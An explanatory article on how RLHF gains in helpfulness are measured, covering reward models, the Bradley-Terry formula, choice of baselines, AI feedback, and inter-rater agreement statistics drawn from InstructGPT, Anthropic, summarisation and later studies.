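# Measuring helpfulness and preference consistency gains from reinforcement learning from human feedback

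## What RLHF trains a model to do, and what a claimed gain says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people tend to choose over the alternatives. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

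Developers who use RLHF usually report that people prefer the trained model, and they often give a percentage. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the training aims for and exactly what people compared.

### The training pipeline

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reprints guidance that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its raters, the people who judge answers. In one example, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. One sample answer recommends a slow, controlled introduction and a safe place for each animal. Another includes the claim that 70% of homes with several pets have trouble, and recommends feeding the two side by side at every meal. Anthropic comments that the second answer's advice is wrong and its statistic invented.

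A pretrained language model has only learned to continue text, so it may not answer a request at all. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced three more requests for stories.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. A person writes a good reply to the cat-and-dog request, and the developer trains the model to imitate it piece by piece. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Some developers skip it. Bai and colleagues, for example, went straight to comparisons, starting from a model that behaved much as if sample dialogues with a good assistant came before every conversation.

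Next, the model writes several replies to the pet owner, and a human rater decides which are better. The InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Anthropic's raters held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies at each turn.

The developer then trains a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics, connects these numbers to choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

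$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

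To find scores that fit the raters' choices, the developer minimises a loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of recorded comparisons, $y_w$ is the winning answer, and $y_l$ is the losing one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. Suppose the rater chose the slow introduction over the feeding advice. If the reward model scores the slow introduction one point higher, the loss for this comparison is 0.31. If it scores the slow introduction one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction to the scores.

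The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, and a reward of 2 can't be read as a measure of quality on its own. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, therefore set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the human-written summaries in its data. A wide gap between two scores shows that a rater is very likely to choose the higher-scoring answer, not that this answer is far better, since the other may have a small flaw that everybody notices.

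The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more probable. No person needs to judge these replies. The score carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

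Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the answers that the model in training writes, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was under the starting model, the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ takes about 0.3 points off its reward.

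Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. If the reward model had learned that raters like precise figures, training would favour the reply with the invented 70%. The penalty would slow that shift without correcting the reward model's error. Developers differ a good deal in how much they rely on the penalty. Bai and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

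In production, developers seldom run these stages only once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the comparisons, test prompts and reward models. "The RLHF model" in a report may therefore be one of many versions.

### Related methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because Rafailov and colleagues showed that the ideal solution of the penalised problem implies a score for each answer. That score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio above, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer substitutes the score for $r$ in the loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a program that tests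 whether an answer is right. This works for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but not for the example of the cat and the dog.

Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people now use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping approaches. When a program can check the answers, developers often skip preference training altogether because, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), it shapes taste well but does little for correctness. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers of Mellum 2, a recent language model, chose RLVR because every training prompt had an automatic check and they wanted to avoid the noise of a reward model.

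Newer recipes still use RLHF, sometimes with human raters involved only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes the prompts for its RLHF stage from Anthropic's public data but ignores the human choices recorded there, and an existing public reward model supplies all the scores. A rising score in such a run shows improvement by the reward model's measure, but only people can judge whether they like the answers better.

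### What the founding studies meant by "helpful"

Raters define a good answer through their choices, because none of the formulas contains a definition. "Helpful" in a reported gain therefore means roughly what the raters took it to mean.

Ouyang and colleagues told raters that a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. It should be clear, answer the question the user meant to ask, and not ramble. But the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so raters had to infer the intention from the text alone. The researchers acknowledged that a rater's reading could differ from what the user wanted. For example, a rater can't know whether the person who wrote the cat-and-dog request wanted one line or a full plan.

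Anthropic's study took a looser approach. Bai and colleagues did not aim to define helpfulness and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the word as they saw fit. These raters typed the requests themselves, so they did not have to guess at a stranger's intention, though people paid to think of requests are not quite ordinary users. The researchers told them that the assistant should help as a friend or a subject expert would, and that they should not reward it for saying anything false. Raters did not always follow the second instruction, and often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

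In their summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues set the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and trained the raters to judge as they did. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary.

### Three senses of preference consistency

"Preference consistency" can mean three things. The first is whether a model's answers match what raters prefer, which is what RLHF trains for. The second is whether raters, given the same comparison, agree with each other (inter-rater agreement) and with their own earlier choices (test-retest agreement). The third is whether a model's own choices are consistent with one another. For example, a model that picks answer A over B and B over C should also pick A over C.

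A reward model can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with people's judgments. It gives each answer to a prompt a single score, so its preferences among those answers never contradict one another. Yet the reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted only about 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a question about US presidential elections, a reward model at Anthropic strongly preferred a fluent answer with false numbers of electors to one that admitted ignorance, although the researchers had marked the second answer as better.

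Some of the mismatch with raters is unavoidable. Suppose one rater ranks three replies to the pet owner A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but by two votes to one the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model trained on these raters gives each reply a single score, so it has to get at least one of these majorities wrong.

### The six parts of a claimed gain

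Every claim that RLHF made a model better has six parts: the trained model, the baseline (the model or text it is compared with), the prompts, the raters, the question they answered, and the statistic that summarizes their answers. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their smaller RLHF model scored 61%, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The table lists the six parts for the 61% result.

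| Part | In this claim | A change, and what the claim would then be about |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A model with 1.3 billion parameters after RLHF | The 6.7-billion-parameter version: what RLHF does at a larger size |
| Baseline | The summary that the Reddit poster wrote | The same model before RLHF: what RLHF added to imitation |
| Prompts | Reddit posts from a filtered collection | News articles: whether the skill carries over |
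| Raters | Contractors whom the researchers had trained | Ordinary Reddit readers: untrained taste |
| Question | Which summary better conveys the post? | Which is more pleasant to read? A matter of style |
| Statistic | Share of comparisons won | Average mark out of seven: how good the summaries are |

Raters compared each model's summaries separately with the posters' summaries, so the two percentages don't come from a direct comparison between the models. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, 61% and 43% would imply that raters choose the RLHF model's summary over the supervised model's about 67% of the time. That figure is inferred, and a direct comparison would have a different baseline and might give a different result.

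The choice of baseline can change a measured gain a lot, even when everything else stays the same. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time once Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples. The 85% figure includes whatever a user could have gained by prompting GPT-3 better.

Changes in the question put to raters are harder to spot, because the reported percentage doesn't show which criteria they used. Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritize helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model had therefore learned to predict judgments made under different instructions from those used in the evaluation. A friendly, confident reply with an invented statistic might win under the training instructions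 and lose under the later ones.

The statistic matters because a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, doesn't measure how good either side was. A model can beat a poor baseline every time and still write poor summaries. In a separate exercise, the summarisation raters scored each summary from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries and to 23% of the posters' own. Unlike a win rate, these scores support a claim about how often a summary is excellent.

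## Choosing the comparison, and the gains reported against each baseline

Ouyang and colleagues compared their largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, against several baselines. It had a win rate of 85% over plain GPT-3 and 73% over GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. The 73% figure excludes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so it better reflects what RLHF itself added. The table lists the usual baselines and what contributes to a gain over each.

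| Baseline | What a gain over it includes |
|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | Everything after pretraining, plus whatever a good prompt could have achieved |
| Prompted model | What training adds to a good prompt |
| Supervised model | What RLHF adds to imitation |
| Human-written text | The model's standing against particular writers, whatever training produced it |
| Earlier RLHF model | Whatever changed between the two versions |
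| Another developer's model | Every difference between the two models |

The right baseline depends on the question. Someone who can write a good prompt needs to know whether training adds anything beyond the prompt, and a company choosing between two products may care only about how they compare. The supervised model is usually the best baseline for measuring the effect of RLHF itself, because RLHF starts from that model in the standard pipeline.

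### Raw and prompted models

A raw pretrained model is easy to beat because it may not attempt the task at all. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But the small model had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF alone can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

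Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt for GPT-3, and the team used the one whose answers scored highest with the reward model. This prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 from 85 ± 3% to 71 ± 4% (95% confidence intervals). On the Bradley-Terry scale, InstructGPT's lead fell from about 1.7 points to about 0.9, so by that estimate the prompt closed roughly half the gap between the two models.

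The test prompts may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, since customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT. People who wrote for GPT-3 tended not to phrase their requests as instructions. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

The baseline matters just as much for the study's more specific findings. Raters found that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and less often failed to follow the instruction altogether. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Those rates don't include the supervised model in between, so supervised fine-tuning on careful demonstrations may account for part or even all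 of the improvement.

Bai and colleagues reported their main results as win rates over their starting model, which already behaved much like a prompted one. This excludes much of the easy gain they would have shown over a raw baseline.

In one of the researchers' coding tests, whether RLHF showed a gain depended on the baseline. They took a model trained on Python code, applied RLHF with ordinary conversations, and found that it solved more programming problems than before. But the original code model, without RLHF, did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

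### The supervised model

InstructGPT's win rate against its supervised baseline was 73.4 ± 2%. Ouyang and colleagues had chosen the version of the supervised model with the highest reward model score, so the baseline was not carelessly trained.

The figure is higher than the 71% against prompted GPT-3, which is odd because the same study ranks the supervised model above the prompted one, and a better baseline should be harder to beat. The margins of error are two points for one figure and four for the other, so the true order could be the reverse. A difference of two or three points between win rates against different baselines is therefore weak evidence about which baseline is better.

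Supervised baselines also differ widely. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The study's own supervised model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts, also did better than either.

The researchers thought that the public collections contained the wrong kind of task. The collections favour classification and question answering, which are easy to mark automatically but made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A developer who uses an existing supervised model as the baseline may therefore report a larger gain than one who trains a supervised model on prompts like those customers send.

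These results also let us check how safely one comparison can be inferred from two others. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time, and the supervised model to the T0 model also about 73%. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, InstructGPT would beat the T0 model 88% of the time, but it won 79% in the direct comparison. Against FLAN, the formula predicts 87%, but InstructGPT won 78%.

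So the inference overstated the gain by about nine points in both cases. The same formula produced the 67% inferred earlier for the summarisation models and the estimate that a prompt closed half of GPT-3's gap, so neither figure deserves more trust than these two inferences.

In the summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues compared a small RLHF model with a supervised model ten times its size. The RLHF model scored 61% and the supervised model 43%. To check that their supervised training was sound, they applied the same procedure to news articles and obtained slightly better automatic scores than the best published systems of mid-2019.

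Raters gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size. The RLHF model also did better on accuracy and readability, but its biggest advantage was in how much of the post's important information it covered. Its summaries were also longer, which explains part of its lead.

Even a well-handled supervised baseline is open to the objection that the RLHF model has had more human work. InstructGPT's raters wrote demonstrations and also ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. A gain over the supervised model shows that the extra work helped, but not that it helped more than spending the same hours on additional demonstrations would have.

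In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of open models, Meta's researchers compared 180 handwritten answers with answers from their supervised model and found that the model's were often as good. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved their effort to comparisons, eventually collecting more than a million. If a model already writes as well as its demonstrators, more demonstrations of the same quality probably won't help much. But this judgement rested on 180 examples, and a direct test would have needed two models trained on equal budgets.

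### AI feedback in place of human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a supervised model and added a comparison with a model they trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a language model replaces the human raters during training.

The researchers asked a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model which of each pair of answers was better. They repeated the question with the order reversed and averaged the results, because the order could affect the model's choice. They then trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way. The RLHF run used human choices between the same kinds of answers, and both runs started from the same small version of PaLM 2.

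Human raters ranked the models' answers, with no ties allowed. They preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one 73% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts and 64% of the time for helpful dialogue. They preferred the RLAIF model to the supervised one 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for dialogue. When raters compared RLAIF and RLHF directly, RLAIF won 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue, so there was no detectable difference between the two.

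The gain over the supervised model therefore came from training on comparisons, and people liked the result even when an AI had made those comparisons. Combining human and AI feedback brought no improvement over human feedback alone. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

In another variant, the model that training started from also gave the feedback, scoring answers directly without a separate reward model. Raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time for helpful dialogue. Since no better model was involved, at least some of the gain in such experiments seems to come from drawing out what the starting model could already do.

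The gap between the two tasks may be partly due to the baselines. For summaries, the supervised model had learned to imitate Reddit posters, who are not especially good at summarising. For dialogue, the baseline was a version of PaLM 2 that Google had trained to follow instructions in general, which may have been harder to improve on. The tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this study whether the baselines contributed to the gap.

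For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately rather than comparing answers in pairs, because many pairs were equally safe. They called 64% of the supervised model's answers harmless, 76% of the RLHF model's and 88% of the RLAIF model's. This was the only task with a clear difference between human and AI feedback.

The human choices in the experiment came from two older public datasets, one from the 2020 summarisation study and one from Anthropic in 2022. AI feedback tied with those labels, but it might not match the choices of carefully selected specialists.

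### Human-written text

In the 2020 study, the Reddit posters' summaries were both the baseline and the texts that the supervised models had learned to imitate. A perfect imitator would win about half of its comparisons with them, and even the large supervised model won fewer than that. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation does not distinguish good examples from bad ones, so a model learns from the poor summaries too. RLHF rewards whatever raters are likely to choose, so a model can become better than the summaries it first imitated.

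A baseline of human-written text can be strong in one study and weak in another. In the 2020 study, the posters' summaries beat the supervised model's. When Lee and colleagues used summaries from the same collection, the posters' summaries were the easier baseline: their RLHF model won 80% of the time against them and 73% against the supervised model. The two teams used different models and raters, and either difference could explain the reversal.

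Some human-written text is a poor standard for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues considered training on a popular collection of news articles with reference summaries, but found that their raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. A program that only copied those sentences could therefore have beaten the human-written summaries.

To find better writers, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic hired people with good reviews and a record of professional writing. They showed these writers some examples and asked them to write conversations between a person and a nearly ideal assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had their models write a new one. Crowdworkers ranked the writer's reply and the models' replies.

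The researchers say in summary that their model was preferred to the writers about 57% of the time. In their detailed account, the figure is 56% for the model trained to be both helpful and harmless, and 51% for a model trained only to be helpful. Taken at face value, the first model is somewhat ahead of professional writers and the second is level with them.

The researchers cautioned that many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and thought they could easily have come up with harder ones. They also doubted that people would get much practical value from help with such requests. In one of their examples, a user asks to be told all about fracking, and the professional begins by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works. Beating that reply is weak evidence of how the model would compare with a knowledgeable assistant.

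The way the researchers chose the model's replies may also have helped the model. For each prompt, the model wrote 17 replies, and the researchers used the one with the median score from their reward model. This avoided showing only the model's best work, but it also filtered out the model's occasional very bad replies, and the writers' replies were not filtered this way.

### Earlier versions and rival models

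An earlier RLHF model is a good baseline for testing a change to the training recipe, as long as nothing else changes. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues tested whether it helped to keep collecting comparisons on the newest models' answers and retrain about once a week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained on older data. But the new model was also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so this comparison could not show whether the weekly updates helped.

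The researchers then ran a controlled version, training two models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One model's data came entirely from the start of the project. The other's was an even mixture of early and later data, including comparisons between answers from recent RLHF models. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Both models had been through RLHF, so this comparison measures the gain from fresher data rather than the gain from RLHF itself.

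Most comparisons between generations of a model aren't controlled in this way. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes large improvements in human preference over the older Gemma 1.1 7B. Users of the older model could learn from this result that the new generation was better. But the new models also came in different sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, and had their own pretraining, so the result can't be used to measure how much RLHF helped.

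Meta's main human evaluation, in 2023, compared its chat models with those of other developers. Three raters judged each of about 4,000 prompts. The largest model was nearly even with ChatGPT. *Llama 2* reports that the model won 36% of these comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it lost the remaining 32.5%. Meta's models did far better against other open models. The 34-billion-parameter version, for example, won more than 75% of the time against Vicuna and Falcon models of similar size.

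The result against ChatGPT depended partly on how Meta had prompted ChatGPT. When Meta removed the general instructions it had placed before ChatGPT's conversations, Llama 2's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. Using a rival product as a baseline therefore also involves choosing its prompt. Meta also acknowledged that its evaluation contained no coding or reasoning prompts, on which the comparison could have gone differently.

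Meta tracked its model from supervised fine-tuning through five versions of RLHF. At each step it estimated the win rate against ChatGPT, first using its own reward models as judges and then using GPT-4. GPT-4 favoured the final version more than 60% of the time. The estimated win rates rose during training, which suggests that RLHF helped. But these estimates came from model judges, while the human raters in the main evaluation compared finished models.

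### Before and after preference training in 2025 and 2026

Those founding studies used models that are now several generations old, and Anthropic's 2022 dataset is also dated. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider it low in quality by current standards because it relied on answers from weak models and on crowdworkers with limited quality control.

A team at NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters for science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters for code needed experience as software engineers. The team trained reward models on these comparisons and used them for RLHF on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For comparison, the team repeated the RLHF with an older reward model.

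| Model | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this RLHF stage | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| After RLHF, English reward model | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| After RLHF, multilingual reward model | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| After RLHF, older reward model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

All three tests use open-ended prompts, and language models grade the answers. MT Bench has 80 two-part tasks, Arena Hard has 500 difficult requests from real users, and WildBench has 1,024 varied ones.

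Every score rose, so RLHF could still improve a capable model by these measures in 2025. The size of the gain depended heavily on the reward model, ranging from about 7 to about 25 points on Arena Hard. The training prompts also differed between runs, so the reward models may not explain the whole range.

The multilingual reward model produced the smallest gains, although it scored highest of the three on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can pick out the better answer. Length had more effect on the English reward model's scores, which may have contributed to its larger gains.

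This comparison differs slightly from the one behind InstructGPT's 73.4%. The baseline here was already a finished assistant, so the table shows the gain from a further round of RLHF rather than the gain from adding RLHF to imitation training. The scores also come from automatic judges, so they don't measure how often people would prefer the new answers.

Open training recipes make the stages easier to evaluate separately. *Tulu 3* divides its recipe into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so a researcher can test the model after each stage. It also reserves a set of tests that did not guide development. Developers choose settings by looking at test results, so a gain on those same tests may partly reflect that selection.

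The measured gain also depends on when the developer stops training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another family of open models, describes preference tuning with a version of DPO on 150,000 to 260,000 pairs of answers. Performance improved with more tuning up to a point and then got worse, and the best stopping point differed from task to task, so the developers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes. A single before-and-after figure reflects one stopping point, which may suit some tasks better than others.

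Even a well-controlled comparison of a model before and after a training stage measures that stage's effect only at its place in the sequence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths. All five begin with supervised fine-tuning. One stops there, one adds DPO, one adds a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, and two use both methods in opposite orders. The study is about the values that models express, but the same problem arises with helpfulness. For example, DPO might add five points right after supervised fine-tuning, but only two after a round of reinforcement learning has already fixed the most obvious faults.

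A laboratory that wants to show what RLHF contributed to a new model could use this design, though training several versions of a large model is expensive. At a minimum, it would need to report results from just before and just after the RLHF stage, using the same prompts and judges. Those judges would have to include people if the claim is about what people prefer.

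## Collecting human judgments and checking that they are consistent

After choosing a baseline, a developer has to decide how raters will record their judgments, what they may know about the answers, and whom to hire. These decisions affect the measured gain. It also matters whether another rater, or the same rater a few days later, would have made the same judgment.

### Choices, rankings and scores

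In the simplest format, raters choose between two answers. This is quick, and raters don't need to agree on what a score of 5 means. Lambert's *Preference Data* reports that developers commonly train on such relative judgments and keep scores only as extra information.

Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to collect comparisons faster. But comparisons from the same ranking depend on one another. If a rater misreads one of nine answers, the eight comparisons that include it may be wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together. In an evaluation, too, the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers carry much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts and raters.

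Unlike choices and rankings, scores show how good each answer is, but raters may use the scale differently. Written rules help make scores consistent. In the summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues told raters to give a summary at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy if it included anything the post did not mention. InstructGPT's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about its faults, then ranked all the answers.

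Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that raters agreed almost as well when scoring answers as when choosing between them, after a correction for chance. Researchers often assume that choosing is more reliable. The study used 33 raters from a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data. The raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the answers in each pair or declared no preference. The researchers then inferred each rater's choices from the scores. Before the correction for chance, two raters agreed on 59% of pairs when they chose directly and on 54% when their choices were inferred from their scores.

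However, a rater's direct choice matched the choice implied by that rater's own scores only 60% of the time, so changing the format changed the verdict about as often as changing the rater did. Raters did the two tasks on different occasions, so some of these mismatches may be ordinary inconsistency over time. The pairs that raters disagreed on most in one format were also mostly different from those they disagreed on most in the other.

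### Ties and strength of preference

Raters who can mark a tie don't have to invent a preference between equally good answers, but they can also use ties to avoid hard comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties and then dropped them when training the reward model. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. It then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert treats the length of the scale and the tie option as design choices that change the data.

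The rule for counting ties can change the reported agreement a lot. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, agreement is 59% when two raters must give exactly the same verdict, but 81% when "no preference" counts as compatible with any verdict.

A tie can also mean either that both answers are good or that both are bad. When Yeh, Tao and colleagues re-examined some of Anthropic's data in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), they let raters answer "both are good" or "both are bad". In the harmlessness data, raters often answered that both were bad. If raters have to choose between two bad answers, the reward model still learns to score the chosen one higher.

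Strength of preference helps show how far to trust a judgment. Raters in the summarisation study marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each rater, the researchers estimated the confidence level above which the rater's choices would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They used only choices above that level to select reward models, but for training it was better to include the less confident choices too.

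### Blinding and random order

Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, because someone who expects the new model to be better may look for reasons to choose it. Hiding the names doesn't fully solve this if a model has a recognisable style.

Developers should also randomise which answer comes first. If some raters tend to pick the first answer when they are unsure, always putting the trained model's answer first inflates the measured gain. With random order, these raters still favour the first answer, but the effect is spread over both models and pulls the win rate towards 50% instead of towards one model.

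Raters can prefer the first answer more often without being influenced by its position. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, raters preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first answers also received higher scores when raters judged them one at a time, so the researchers concluded that these answers were better.

Stiennon and colleagues also hid the Reddit post from their raters until the raters had written down what they understood from each summary. Someone who has already read the post can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them.

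### Instructions, screening and feedback

Instructions to raters are most useful where criteria conflict. In the final InstructGPT evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness generally came first, but raters could favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical advice. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Rules like these reduce disagreement, but they also make the win rate partly reflect the developer's priorities.

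Ouyang and colleagues screened the raters who produced their training data. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers favoured those whose flags and rankings matched their own at least 75% of the time. They did not screen the held-out raters, whose judgments they used only for evaluation.

The summarisation team went further because, in an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. New raters completed paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Later, 10–20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool, so the team could compare raters, discuss disagreements with them and dismiss the weakest. To check whether standards were drifting, the team also had raters compare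 the supervised model's summaries with the Reddit posters' own in most batches. How often raters preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

Anthropic used lighter checks. About 20 crowdworkers supplied most of its early data, and the researchers assessed them on the quality of their conversations rather than on whether their judgments matched anyone else's. The researchers hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

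Close supervision makes sense when the researchers know what they want, as they did with summaries. But high agreement is then partly a result of selection, because a careful rater with unusual tastes may fail the test. Close supervision may not improve the reward model either, since Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

### Measuring agreement

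Raw agreement is the share of comparisons in which two raters make the same choice. Two people who toss coins will agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 60% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.726 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.45, which means the raters were 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

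Chance agreement depends on the options raters have. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, raters chose the first answer 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 36% of the time, so the observed 59% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36. InstructGPT's raters could also declare ties. If its 72.6% agreement figure counts a tie as a third option, chance agreement was probably below 50% and kappa above 0.45.

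A weighted kappa suits scores because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters gave identical scores to only 36% of answers, but their scores differed by one point on another 36%. The weighted kappa was 0.48.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgments of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between judgments paired at random. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For scores, it can be the squared difference. For a choice between two answers, it is 0 if the raters agree and 1 if they don't. InstructGPT's raters disagreed 27.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so alpha is also about 0.45. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a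 negative value means worse than chance.

All of these statistics improve if a researcher removes the worst disagreements before calculating them. Dsouza and Kovatchev's weighted kappa for direct choices rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when they left out the 13% of pairs on which raters disagreed most. An increase would happen with almost any data, so it is weak evidence that the remaining judgments are good.

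### Reported agreement rates

| Who agreed | Agreement | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT training raters with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Answers to varied prompts |
| InstructGPT held-out raters with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% | Answers to varied prompts |
| Summarisation researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% | Summaries from one supervised model |
| Summarisation raters with researchers | 77 ± 2% | Summaries from one supervised model |
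| Anthropic crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% | Replies in conversations |

The rows in this table are not directly comparable, so the low agreement among Anthropic's raters doesn't necessarily mean they were worse than the others. Some rows compare people within one group, and others compare two groups. The raters also had different instructions and training. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison in which either person was indifferent, which removes many hard cases and so raises agreement.

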